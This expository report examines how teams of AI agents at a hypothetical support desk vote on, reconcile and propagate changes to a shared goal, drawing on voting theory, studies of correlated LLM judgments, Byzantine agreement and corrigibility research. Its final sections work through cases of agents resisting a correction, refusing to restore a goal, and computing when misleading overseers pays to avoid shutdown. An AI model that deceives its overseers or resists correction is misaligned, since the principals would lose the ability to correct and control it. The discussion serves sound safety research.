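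The two-judge rules give different results only when the judges split, so Sah and Stiglitz explain the choice between the rules by looking at those cases. The judges split on 32 per cent of good proposals and 42 per cent of bad ones, so a split is weak evidence against a proposal. The desk should require both approvals if adopting all the proposals that split the judges would do more harm than good.

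The best rule also depends on how readily each judge approves proposals, because a lenient rule can compensate for reluctant judges. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, show that when good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, "either of two" beats "both of two" only if a judge's probabilities of approving a good project and a bad one add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.1, so "both of two" does better. But agents whose instructions contain the ticket target may be reluctant to approve any replacement. If each approved only 50 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of bad ones, "either of two" would produce 22 mistakes per 100 proposals, compared with 26 for "two of three" and 38 for "both of two".

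The general results in Sah and Stiglitz (1988), *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, follow the same pattern. The worse the proposals, the more approvals a committee should require. A simple majority is best when judges are as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one, and when a random proposal would, on average, do as much harm as good. A committee should require more approvals as it grows, but less than one more for each added member.

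### Which rule each design uses

Sah and Stiglitz call the arrangement that requires every approval a hierarchy, a term that could also suggest the centralised design. In their hierarchy, a proposal goes first to the lower level, and the higher level sees it only if the lower level approves. An orchestrator that decides alone is equivalent to the single judge, so it lacks the extra protection against bad proposals that a hierarchy provides in their model.

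For a support desk with five equally good judges, the designs compare as follows:

| How the desk decides | Good proposals adopted | Bad proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator decides alone | 80% | 30% |
| Any one agent can rewrite a shared goal file | over 99% | 83% |
| Three of five peers must approve | 94% | 16% |
| All five peers must approve | 33% | 0.2% |

The term "decentralised" therefore covers the most permissive rule in the table, the strictest, and the one that best balances the two errors. A company that let any of its five agents edit the goal without a vote would adopt most of the bad ideas they considered, while one that required full consensus would miss two-thirds of good corrections.

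A centralised desk becomes a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense if a worker has to find a proposal convincing before passing it up. It would then adopt 64 per cent of good proposals and 9 per cent of bad ones. A company that reserves the final decision for a person adds another judge who must also approve the proposal.

An orchestrator may do worse than a vote, even though it could always hold one. Sah and Stiglitz made this point about hierarchies in general. Someone with the right to intervene also has a duty to intervene when circumstances call for it, and must gather the information to do so. A hierarchy is equivalent to a decentralised organisation only if the people at the top firmly commit themselves not to intervene. An orchestrator that polls the workers but can overrule them is still a single judge, though a better informed one.

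Checking in series saves effort because later judges don't see proposals that earlier ones rejected. With two judges in series, a bad proposal needs 1.3 evaluations on average, whereas a committee of three normally makes three. Sah and Stiglitz thought the cost of evaluation stopped organisations from deciding perfectly. If judges do better than chance, enough of them in the right arrangement can make both errors as rare as desired. For example, if four teams of three judges each considered a proposal, and the desk adopted it when any team approved it unanimously, the desk would adopt 94 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of bad ones.

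The calculation that twelve evaluations produce a nearly perfect decision assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If they are, groups of AI agents might be able to make such decisions about their goals at little cost, because twelve evaluations by language models are much cheaper than twelve by managers.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Multiplying *p* by *p* is correct only if the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that half the time both judges give the same verdict, approving with probability *p*, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The probability of adoption is then ½*p* + ½*p*² when both must approve, and ½*p* + ½*p*(2 − *p*) when one approval is enough.

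| Rule | Good, independent | Good, half shared | Bad, independent | Bad, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| Either of two | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.405 |
| Two of three | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The gap between the two-judge rules halves, from 0.32 to 0.16 for good proposals and from 0.42 to 0.21 for bad ones. The advantage of "two of three" over a single judge also halves. In this simple model, the share of common draws equals the correlation between two judges' votes on proposals of the same quality. A correlation of 0.9 would remove 90 per cent of the gap, so the choice of rule would make little difference.

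The most relevant measurements come from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), in which Li and Hai applied Sah and Stiglitz's model to language models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model voted on every item once at its least random setting and three times at a more random one.

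Repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical. Li and Hai estimated that the hidden scores behind the yes-or-no votes had a median correlation of 1.00 across models and tasks, and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes from one model reduced the average loss by only 0.001, on a scale where rejecting every good proposal gives a loss of 1.

Different models were less alike, but far from independent. The hidden scores of freely downloadable models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Votes correlate less strongly than the hidden scores that produce them. For judges with approval rates like those above, a correlation of 0.6 between scores corresponds to a little under 0.4 between votes.

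Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found nearly the same figure by another route. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the dataset. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

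*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With *r* = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 and five are worth about 2.

Adding more judges doesn't eliminate errors if their hidden scores are correlated. Li and Hai's formula for the error rate of an infinitely large committee that decides by majority is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*a*)/√*ρ*), where *a* is one judge's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *ρ* = 0.6 and the judges used above, such a committee would adopt 86 per cent of good proposals and 25 per cent of bad ones. Three equally accurate but independent judges would adopt more of the good proposals and fewer of the bad ones.

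### How much variety helps

The support company could run each agent on a different model. On all seven benchmarks tested in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus among different models selected better answers than a single model checking its own work. Another model would therefore probably judge an orchestrator's proposed goal better than the orchestrator would.

But a panel often does no better than its best member. Kohli's panel scored 72.0 per cent on one dataset, where the best judge scored 71.8, and scored below the best judge on the other two. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the majority often outvoted a correct model. These comparisons slightly favour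 the best member, because researchers can use the answer key to identify it. A support desk has no answer key for its goal, so it could easily put the wrong agent in charge.

It is also unclear whether buying from different developers makes much difference. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Sharing a developer added only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the leaderboard. After accounting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of belonging to the same family. But *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a clear difference among 17 models that answer questions about images, with a correlation of 0.67 within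 families and 0.53 between them.

Better models may not be more independent either, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Choosing a goal is more like forecasting than like solving a reasoning puzzle, because an agent that recommends a new target is predicting what will happen if the desk pursues it.

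All these measurements of error require a known right answer, and models may behave differently when there isn't one. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), panels of three models from different developers gave verdicts that correlated at 0.90 or more when they checked reviews against a list of planted errors. When they judged whether a criticism of a paper was justified, without an answer key, the correlation was 0.32 to 0.58. Models might therefore disagree more about a goal than about a fact. This would help only if the disagreement reflected different insights rather than noise.

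### Five copies of one model

If all five support agents are copies of one model and read the same evidence, the choice between an orchestrator and a vote has little effect on which proposals they adopt. As the correlation between judges approaches 1, the results of every rule in the tables above approach those of a single judge, so the unanimity rule becomes less strict and the shared goal file becomes less permissive.

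Copies of one model can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 small and medium-sized models estimate quantities before any discussion. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 across questions, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. On any given question, all the copies missed in the same direction by nearly the same amount, and the remaining differences between them were independent. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent.

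Some simple remedies did little to correct the error that agents share. Making the models' output more random changed it by about 1 per cent at most. Three rounds of debate brought a team's answers closer together, reducing their spread by 93 per cent, but left the shared error unchanged. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that having one model use different reasoning strategies across several attempts didn't solve the problem of shared error in competition mathematics.

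A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. In one of Kohli's datasets, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items but were wrong about 9.1 per cent of those. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. Li and Hai point out that unanimity can even count against a proposal. If judges are more likely to err together on bad proposals than on good ones, a five-to-none vote may be a worse sign than a four-to-one vote.

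Errors can also come from shared evidence. *EAIR* (2026), which classifies the risks of company agents working together, gives the example of procurement, product and finance agents that each approve a proposal based on the same dashboard. The record then appears to show three independent confirmations. If all five support agents judge the ticket target by the falling number of open tickets, they share one piece of evidence, even if they run on different models.

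This suggests that giving copies different evidence is a more promising way to make them useful as separate judges. Each agent could contact its own random sample of customers before voting. The copies would still share any bias in how they interpret the answers, but their sampling errors would differ. No measurement here covers agents with different evidence, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

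Choosing the right number of required approvals helps even when judges' errors are correlated. Li and Hai estimated each judge's habits from half of their items and tested different thresholds on the other half. Averaged over several assumptions about how harmful each type of error is, a simple majority had a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit those harms reduced the loss to 52.50, even when they treated errors as independent. Accounting for the correlations reduced it only a little more, to 50.77. So a company should first work out which error would hurt its customers more, and can refine the rule afterwards.

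### Accepting the reasons but not the conclusion

So far, each judge has given one verdict. The company might also want to know why the group changed its goal, but the majority votes on the reasons can contradict the majority vote on the change.

Suppose three support agents consider replacing the ticket target with "fewer customers with unsolved problems". They agree that the desk should make the change if and only if two things are true: the number of open tickets no longer shows how customers are doing, and the agents can reliably tell when a problem is solved.

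| Agent | The ticket count misleads | Agents can tell when a problem is solved | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billing | Yes | No | No |
| Passwords | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each agent's own answers are consistent. The group accepts both reasons for the change and agrees that together they are enough to justify it, yet rejects the change by two votes to one.

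Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit generalised it to other groups as the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can meet all four of these conditions: handle every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members equally, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

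The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two common procedures. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes only on the reasons and draws the conclusion from those votes, so the support desk would change its goal. In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on whether to change the goal, so the desk would keep the ticket target.

These procedures also lead to different errors. Suppose each of the three agents judges each of the two reasons correctly 80 per cent of the time, and each judgement is independent of all the others.

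| Reasons that are actually true | Desk changes goal, voting on reasons | Desk changes goal, voting on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 70% |
| Only one | 9% | 7% |

Voting on the reasons catches more needed corrections but also produces slightly more wrongful revisions. When both reasons are true, the procedures give different results about one time in ten. The dilemma will arise less often if the agents share their errors, because copies that give the same answers can't produce a split like the one above.

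A premise-based vote gives the company a checkable verdict on each reason, but it may commit the agents to a goal that most of them voted against. It also gives an agent a motive to misreport its views. The billing agent opposes the change because it doubts that agents can tell when a problem is solved. If it also falsely claimed that the ticket count was reliable, the majority against the count would disappear and the desk would keep its goal. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation (2014)* formalises such manipulation and studies how hard it is for an agent to work out whether it can succeed.

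A conclusion-based vote removes that motive and never imposes a change that most agents reject. But it leaves the group with no collective reasons for its decision. If the company asked why the desk had kept the ticket target, the agents could report only the vote, and nobody would know what evidence might change the result.

A third way to avoid the contradiction is to require more than two thirds of the agents to agree before the group takes a position on any question. With five agents, that means four. If four accept the first reason and four accept the second, at least three must accept both, so at most two can reject the change, and the contradiction can't arise. However, the group will often reach no position, and the old goal then stays in force by default, which makes missed corrections more likely.

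The group can also avoid the dilemma if its members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List (2002) proves in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting is then consistent. Discussion might produce such an order, but a company can't count on it. Choosing agents that think alike would make such an order more likely, but would lose much of the benefit of having several judges.

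Leaving the decision to an orchestrator removes the dilemma, because a single consistent judge's conclusion follows from its own reasoning. The desk's decisions are then only as accurate as that one judge, and the other agents' views count only as far as the orchestrator considers them.

Whichever procedure the company chooses, asking for reasons shows the agents where they disagree. The billing agent's only objection is that agents can't tell when a problem is solved. Before voting again, the desk could mark a week's tickets as solved or unsolved, then phone the customers to see how often the agents were right.

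## How a new goal reaches every agent

Suppose the complaints, billing and password agents vote to replace the ticket target with "fewer customers with unsolved problems". The other two agents are busy and don't vote. Their instructions still contain the old target, so the desk has chosen a new goal that not all its agents share yet.

### When only some agents change

An agent with an outdated copy of the goal keeps pursuing the old one. If the two uninformed agents each close 30 unsolved tickets a day and the other three each reopen 20, the number of open tickets stays the same, even though all five are doing good work by the goal they have.

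The uninformed agents may also undo the change. The reopened tickets look to them like a growing backlog, and the new wording in a shared file looks like a mistake, so one of them may put the old wording back. Restarting an agent from stored instructions would also bring back the old goal. If the agents can see each other's positions, an uninformed majority could pull the others back to the old goal, as in De Marzo and colleagues' simulations.

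One network has an orchestrator that directs four workers, and another has five peers. In the first, the orchestrator rewrites its plan once and sends four messages. It must also withdraw the assignments it has handed out, because an instruction such as "close tickets 400 to 600" serves the old goal without mentioning it. If each message independently has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, the chance that all four arrive is only about 66 per cent.

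In a network of peers, each agent that receives the new goal can repeat it to the other three. An agent that misses the first message then usually gets it from another agent, so all four receive the goal about 99.8 per cent of the time, using up to 16 messages. But each retelling can change the wording, and "fewer unsolved tickets" is a different goal from "fewer customers with unsolved problems". An orchestrator can be just as reliable if it asks workers to confirm receipt and resends the message to any that don't answer.

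Delivering the new goal isn't enough in either design, since some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing the old goal after their own instructions had changed. The agents also need to know that the others have adopted the new goal. A support agent that starts reopening tickets has little reason to continue if it suspects that its colleagues will close them again.

### Commitments that a team can end together

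Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque asked how a convoy differs from ordinary traffic, where drivers also coordinate but share no purpose. They had worked out much of the answer a year earlier with a third author.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes a convoy in which driver A is leading driver B home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know the way, this arrangement allows him to speed off and leave B puzzled. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. The convoy can break up even if both drivers are considerate, because neither can be sure how the other will interpret what he does.

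Their solution is the joint persistent goal. A team has such a goal, *p*, when three conditions hold:

- The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true. (Mutual belief means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.)
- They mutually believe that they all want *p* to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, each member either keeps pursuing *p* or, having privately found out that one of these is the case, is committed to making the others believe it too.

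An agent that discovers the goal is pointless may stop pursuing it, but it must tell the others. In the meantime, they can keep working even if they suspect something is wrong, because they can count on a teammate to tell them if their effort is futile.

The goal's relevance depends on a further statement, *q*, which Levesque and colleagues describe as "a reason x may have for keeping the goal". Suppose *p* is "no more than 50 tickets are open" and *q* is the company's reason for that target, "an open ticket usually means a customer is waiting". Getting down to 50 open tickets would achieve the goal, and a faulty product that doubled the number of new tickets might make it impossible. The complaints are instead evidence against *q*. Double-loop correction can begin here, because an agent that finds *q* to be false must tell the others.

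However, *q* has to be the right statement. Levesque and colleagues sometimes leave it out, and without *q*, a team can give up a goal only by achieving it or finding it impossible. They most often use *q* to say that the agent still has some higher goal that *p* serves. That wouldn't help the support desk, because the agents still want customers to have working software. The link between that aim and the ticket count has failed, so *q* needs to state that link.

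Commitments that begin with a request rest on a different reason. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, define requests so that an agent that accepts one is committed for as long as the requester is. In a centralised desk, a worker's *q* would then be "the orchestrator still wants this", and forty complaints don't make that false. The orchestrator's commitment can rest on a reason about customers, but the definition doesn't require a worker to report evidence against that reason. Peers that all have the reason about customers can each discover that it is no longer true, and workers could too if the orchestrator gave them that reason with the request.

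The theory also covers disagreement only briefly. If the fifth agent thinks *q* is false and the others don't, the team has no mutual belief that would release it. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief. In a footnote, they suggest that *q* could also serve as an escape clause that ends the commitment if the members can't resolve a disagreement or if an expiry date has passed.

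An expiry date would be easy to add to a support desk's goal. If the ticket target lapsed every three months unless the agents or the company renewed it, deadlocked agents would no longer keep the old goal by default. The desk would sometimes lose a good goal, and it would still have to choose a replacement.

### STEAM and the helicopters that waited

Tambe built these ideas into STEAM, the 1997 system for team agents described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, after a series of failures by his agents, which flew simulated helicopters in military training exercises. In one exercise, the commander broke off an attack and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A third company ran out of ammunition and failed to infer that it couldn't continue its mission.

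Tambe's group first tried adding a special rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. The pilots had instructions for their own actions but no explicit record of which tasks belonged to the team, so they couldn't work out when they needed to share information with each other.

In STEAM, a leader announces each team task and repeats the announcement until every member has committed to it. Every agent keeps its own copy of the "team state", a record of what the team mutually believes, and may change it only as part of a team task. When an agent learns something that ends the task and isn't in the team state, it broadcasts the news.

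For example, a pilot that spotted a tank on the route told the others to abandon the flight plan and evade, and added the tank's position and direction because they would need these for the next task. A message about a new goal at the support desk should likewise include whatever the agents need to act on it, such as how to tell when a problem is solved and which old tickets to reopen.

Any pilot could therefore end a task for everyone, which is a decentralised way to spread a change. But the leader chose the next task, and subordinates that disagreed went along with it. Tambe left negotiation for later research. The pilots also recognised only the reasons for ending a task that the programmers had written down. When human experts decided that helicopters should avoid enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the developers added one such condition and the evasive manoeuvres, and STEAM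 handled the communication with the team. If nobody had written *q* into the support desk's version, the complaints would not trigger a broadcast.

### When a message is worth sending

Keeping everyone informed takes a lot of messages, which can be slow or, in a battle, dangerous. STEAM agents therefore compare the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence. Let *τ* be the probability that the others don't already know the news, *C*ₘ the cost of the confusion if they don't, and *C*꜀ the cost of the message. An agent sends the message when

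*τ* × *C*ₘ > *C*꜀.

Helicopter pilots flying in clear weather announce enemy tanks, but they don't announce that they have reached a point on the route, because everyone can see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. On the support desk, if confusion about the goal would be 100 times as bad as sending a message, an agent should announce a change whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that some of the others haven't heard.

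The decision is harder for an agent that isn't sure the goal has lapsed. Let *δ* be the probability that it has, and *C*ₙ the cost of a false alarm. Now the agent should announce the end of the goal only when

*δ* × *τ* × *C*ₘ > *C*꜀ + (1 − *δ*) × *C*ₙ.

After reading the complaints, the fifth support agent put the chance that the ticket target was wrong at 40 per cent. Suppose *τ* is 0.9 and the three costs are 100 for confusion, 1 for a message and 80 for a false alarm. The left side is then 36, which is less than the 49 on the right, so the agent shouldn't declare that the goal no longer holds. STEAM also has a weaker message for such cases, which warns only that the task is under threat. This warning brings less benefit than a definite announcement, but Tambe sets its false-alarm cost at zero. An agent with a rule like this could raise its doubts well before it was sure of them.

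Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions. The version that used the cost rule completed its mission every time. A version that always communicated also completed every mission, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and the simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six helicopters. A third version, which communicated only when the stakes were high, got stuck on the way to the battle position under normal conditions. In a different domain, where armed helicopters escorted transport helicopters, this third version managed with one or two messages until Tambe made the transports arrive late.

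These results support selective communication, but they depend on costs that Tambe's group supplied, usually just as "low", "medium" or "high". Human experts set the missions, so the experiments measured how well a team coordinates while pursuing a given goal.

### Reorganising the work

A new goal may also need different jobs. The support desk can't follow up on solved problems if all five agents have roles that end when a ticket closes. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2004), in *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation*, let agents redesign their own organisation. Moise+ describes an organisation in three parts:

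- The structural part sets out roles, groups and the links between them, including who has authority over whom.
- The functional part breaks the group's goals into plans and missions.
- The deontic part states which roles must, or may, take on which missions.

Because these are separate, the company can change one without rewriting the others. It could change the complaints role's mission from filing messages to phoning customers while leaving the role as it is, or it could make reading complaints obligatory instead of only permitted.

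Reorganisation has four phases. In monitoring, an agent detects that the organisation no longer serves its purpose, perhaps because the environment or the purpose has changed. In design, other agents propose alternatives. In selection, one agent picks a proposal, and in implementation an organisation manager carries it out. Hübner and colleagues call their approach decentralised, but it is closer to a hybrid. Many agents can propose changes, but the manager who makes them has authority over all the agents.

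Specialist designers whom the manager brings in must submit proposals. Agents with ordinary roles may do so but don't have to, even though they know best how the work is going. At the support desk, the fifth agent could choose to propose a follow-up role or say nothing.

Each proposal is a step-by-step plan of changes, because the order can matter. If the desk abolishes the role of closing tickets before it creates the role of following them up, some tickets will belong to nobody. Designers also have to deal with commitments that an agent made in a role that no longer exists. The password agent may have told thirty customers that it will close their tickets on Friday unless they reply. Somebody has to decide whether to keep or cancel those promises, or the agent will still be closing tickets under the old goal on Friday. Designers can include steps for this in the plan, but Moise+ has no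 general rule for it.

Hübner and colleagues tried the process on a team of simulated football-playing robots. Nine designers proposed changes, such as a new formation, and a selector learned which to choose at each of five points in a match. It took about 480 matches to learn a good sequence. The monitor started a reorganisation at fixed intervals, so it didn't have to detect problems. The selector learned from goals scored minus goals conceded. The team's purpose never changed, so this kind of learning, like SERO's rule for keeping roles, improves how a group pursues its goal but not the goal itself.

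### Agreement when some agents are unreliable

So far, the agents have passed on the news honestly. A faulty agent might instead tell one colleague that the goal has changed and another that it hasn't. Computer scientists call this behaviour Byzantine, after a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them try to prevent agreement.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved in 1982 that if messages carry no signatures, *n* generals can guarantee agreement despite *f* traitors only if

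*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Three agents therefore can't cope with even one faulty member. Suppose an orchestrator tells worker A to adopt the new goal, and worker B reports that the orchestrator told it to keep the old one. Either B is misreporting or the orchestrator sent conflicting orders, and A can't tell which.

With four agents, each of the three workers tells the other two what it heard from the orchestrator, then follows the majority of the three reports it has. If the orchestrator announces the new goal and one worker misreports it, each honest worker still has two correct reports out of three. If the orchestrator is faulty and sends the workers different orders, all three still end up with the same set of reports and so make the same choice. If there is no majority, they follow a default order fixed in advance, such as keeping the old goal. This takes nine messages instead of three. A desk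 of five agents can tolerate one faulty member, but tolerating two would require seven agents.

If agents sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the problem is solvable for any number of faulty agents, because a worker can no longer misreport what the orchestrator sent. A shared goal file that only an authorised process can edit has a similar effect, because no agent has to rely on another's account of the goal.

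All this guarantees that honest agents adopt the same order, and that they adopt the orchestrator's order if the orchestrator is honest. It doesn't ensure that the goal is right, so if an honest orchestrator sends a bad goal, the honest agents will adopt it. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the others adopt a bad plan, but they explicitly did not try to define a bad plan. A support agent that refused to pass on a goal it thought mistaken would count as faulty, even if it had good reasons.

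### Whether language-model agents can agree

The bound shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents asked to agree won't necessarily follow one. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), existing software for groups of language-model agents doesn't account for Byzantine behaviour and mostly treats errors as honest mistakes.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could agree on a very easy question. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. The game ended early if two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

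In 600 runs without saboteurs, the groups reached a valid agreement 41.6 per cent of the time. Groups using the larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, and those using the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3 per cent. Telling Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present, when there were none, cut their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. A company that warns its agents to be suspicious of one another may therefore make them slower to adopt a change they all accept.

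Adding even one real saboteur to eight honest agents did severe damage. The groups usually ran out of time and seldom stopped on an invalid result. At a support desk, this kind of failure would leave the agents split between two goals rather than all following a corrupted one.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried to fix such failures with a method from classical theory. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B had to agree on a number while saboteurs pushed for high or low values. Before an agent saw the others' proposals, a filter removed the highest and lowest few. In the test below, it removed six from each end regardless of the number of saboteurs.

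| Saboteurs | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

All three rows satisfy the bound, since even 19 agents with 4 saboteurs are well above the minimum of 13. The unfiltered agents failed because the way they responded to each other wasn't a reliable procedure for agreeing. More rounds didn't reliably help. With six saboteurs, which the bound also allows, unfiltered groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

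Each percentage comes from only ten runs, and the saboteurs chose extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer saboteur could stay within the range of the honest agents' values. Both studies also used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so current leading models may agree far more reliably. Still, the large gain from a simple filter is a reason to use ordinary software instead of conversation to spread a goal where possible.

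A filter that helps a group agree can also discard the correct proposal. Suppose the five support agents must agree on how much of their time to spend reopening old tickets. Four propose between 0 and 5 per cent, and the fifth, which has read the complaints, proposes 60 per cent. A filter that drops the highest and lowest proposals would discard the fifth agent's figure in every round, and the agents would quickly agree on a number close to zero.

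## Which goal changes agents may make and which need a human

Suppose all five support agents now share the goal "fewer customers with unsolved problems". After a month, the number of such customers has fallen from 400 to 250, but the number of open tickets has doubled. The change is a success under the new goal, but it would count as a serious failure under the old one.

The company can't tell from either number whether the change was an improvement. A group that pursues any goal competently will usually score well on it, which is why the ticket target looked so good. So a group that can revise its own goal might choose a worse one and still see its results improve every month. To judge the change, somebody needs a standard independent of both goals, such as whether customers renew their contracts.

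### Changes that the evidence can't settle

Even a good standard is of little use if the evidence covers only part of the work. Wang (2026) gives a short proof in *Recursive Organization Improvement*. It compares two situations in which the group observes exactly the same things, but a change helps in one and does harm in the other. Any procedure the group uses will approve the change with the same probability, *q*, in both situations. Its chance of being wrong is therefore 1 − *q* if the change helps and *q* if it does harm. These add up to 1, so the chance of being wrong is at least 1/2 in at least one of the situations.

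In Wang's example, a group makes errors in 20 per cent of its cases and checks half of the cases. A change cuts the error rate to 10 per cent in the half it checks. In the other half, the rate either falls to 10 per cent or rises to 50. The overall rate is therefore either 10 or 30 per cent, and checking the same half more carefully won't show which.

The support desk would have this problem if it heard only from customers who write in. The new goal might help those customers at the expense of those who have given up writing, and neither the agents nor their managers could tell. Feedback from a random sample of all customers would fix this, whether the agents or their managers make the decision.

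### Accepting correction from people

Since a group may adopt a bad goal without finding out, its principal needs to be able to undo the change. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They require at least four things of it:

- It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
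- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

Corrigibility differs from self-correction, in which the agents themselves find the error and choose the remedy. A group can have either ability without the other. The agents on one support desk might switch within a minute to any goal the company sends them, yet never notice that a goal is wrong. Those on another might replace their ticket target themselves, then refuse to restore it when the company finds that the new goal is ruining the business.

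The new goal would give the agents a reason for that refusal, because they would want fewer customers with unsolved problems and would expect the ticket target to lead to more. Soares and colleagues argue that almost any agent that maximises a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different one.

They study this with a shutdown button. The agent gets its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward, *c*, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose a support agent expects a score of 100 if it carries on, and there is a 50 per cent chance the company will press the button. A misleading report would lower that score to 95 but cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent. An honest report earns the agent 50 + 0.5*c* on average and a misleading one 85.5 + 0.1*c*, so the agent does better by misleading the company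 if *c* is below 88.75.

A large reward causes the opposite problem. If alarming the managers raised the chance of shutdown to 90 per cent and again lost the agent 5 points, the agent would do better by alarming them when *c* was above 101.25. Setting *c* at 100, the most the agent could score by carrying on, removes both incentives in this simple case. But Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal had been shown to meet all their requirements.

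Nobody gives a language-model agent an explicit score like this to maximise at every step, so the argument is a reason to test such agents rather than a prediction of what they will do.

Another approach is to make agents uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to let people intervene. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends this idea to two agents and a human. The agents are unsure which of two kinds of game they are playing, and the paper derives conditions under which they would accept human oversight.

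Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty is enough. They imagine an AI system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain about what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, support agents that aim to raise survey scores might be unsure which replies customers like without questioning whether survey scores are the right goal.

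### Asking for a correction, and knowing who may give one

Soares and colleagues also want agents to have no incentive to cause their own shutdown, because an agent that had one might do damage to provoke it. A strict version of this rule for goals could discourage the fifth support agent from passing on the complaints, since they might lead the company to stop the desk. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement, because it may be desirable for agents to encourage shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. A company could likewise let its agents argue for a correction with honest evidence but forbid them to force one by causing trouble.

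An agent also has to know whose corrections to accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. A submissive support agent would change its goal if a customer told it to refund everyone. The distinction is harder to maintain in a group, where an agent gets most of its messages from other agents and may not know whether a message like "the company has changed the goal" is true.

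Even genuine principals may disagree. The model's developer, the company that deploys it and the customer who uses it can all have some claim on an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats the choice of whose interests come first as partly a governance question that better engineering alone can't settle.

### Where people can intervene

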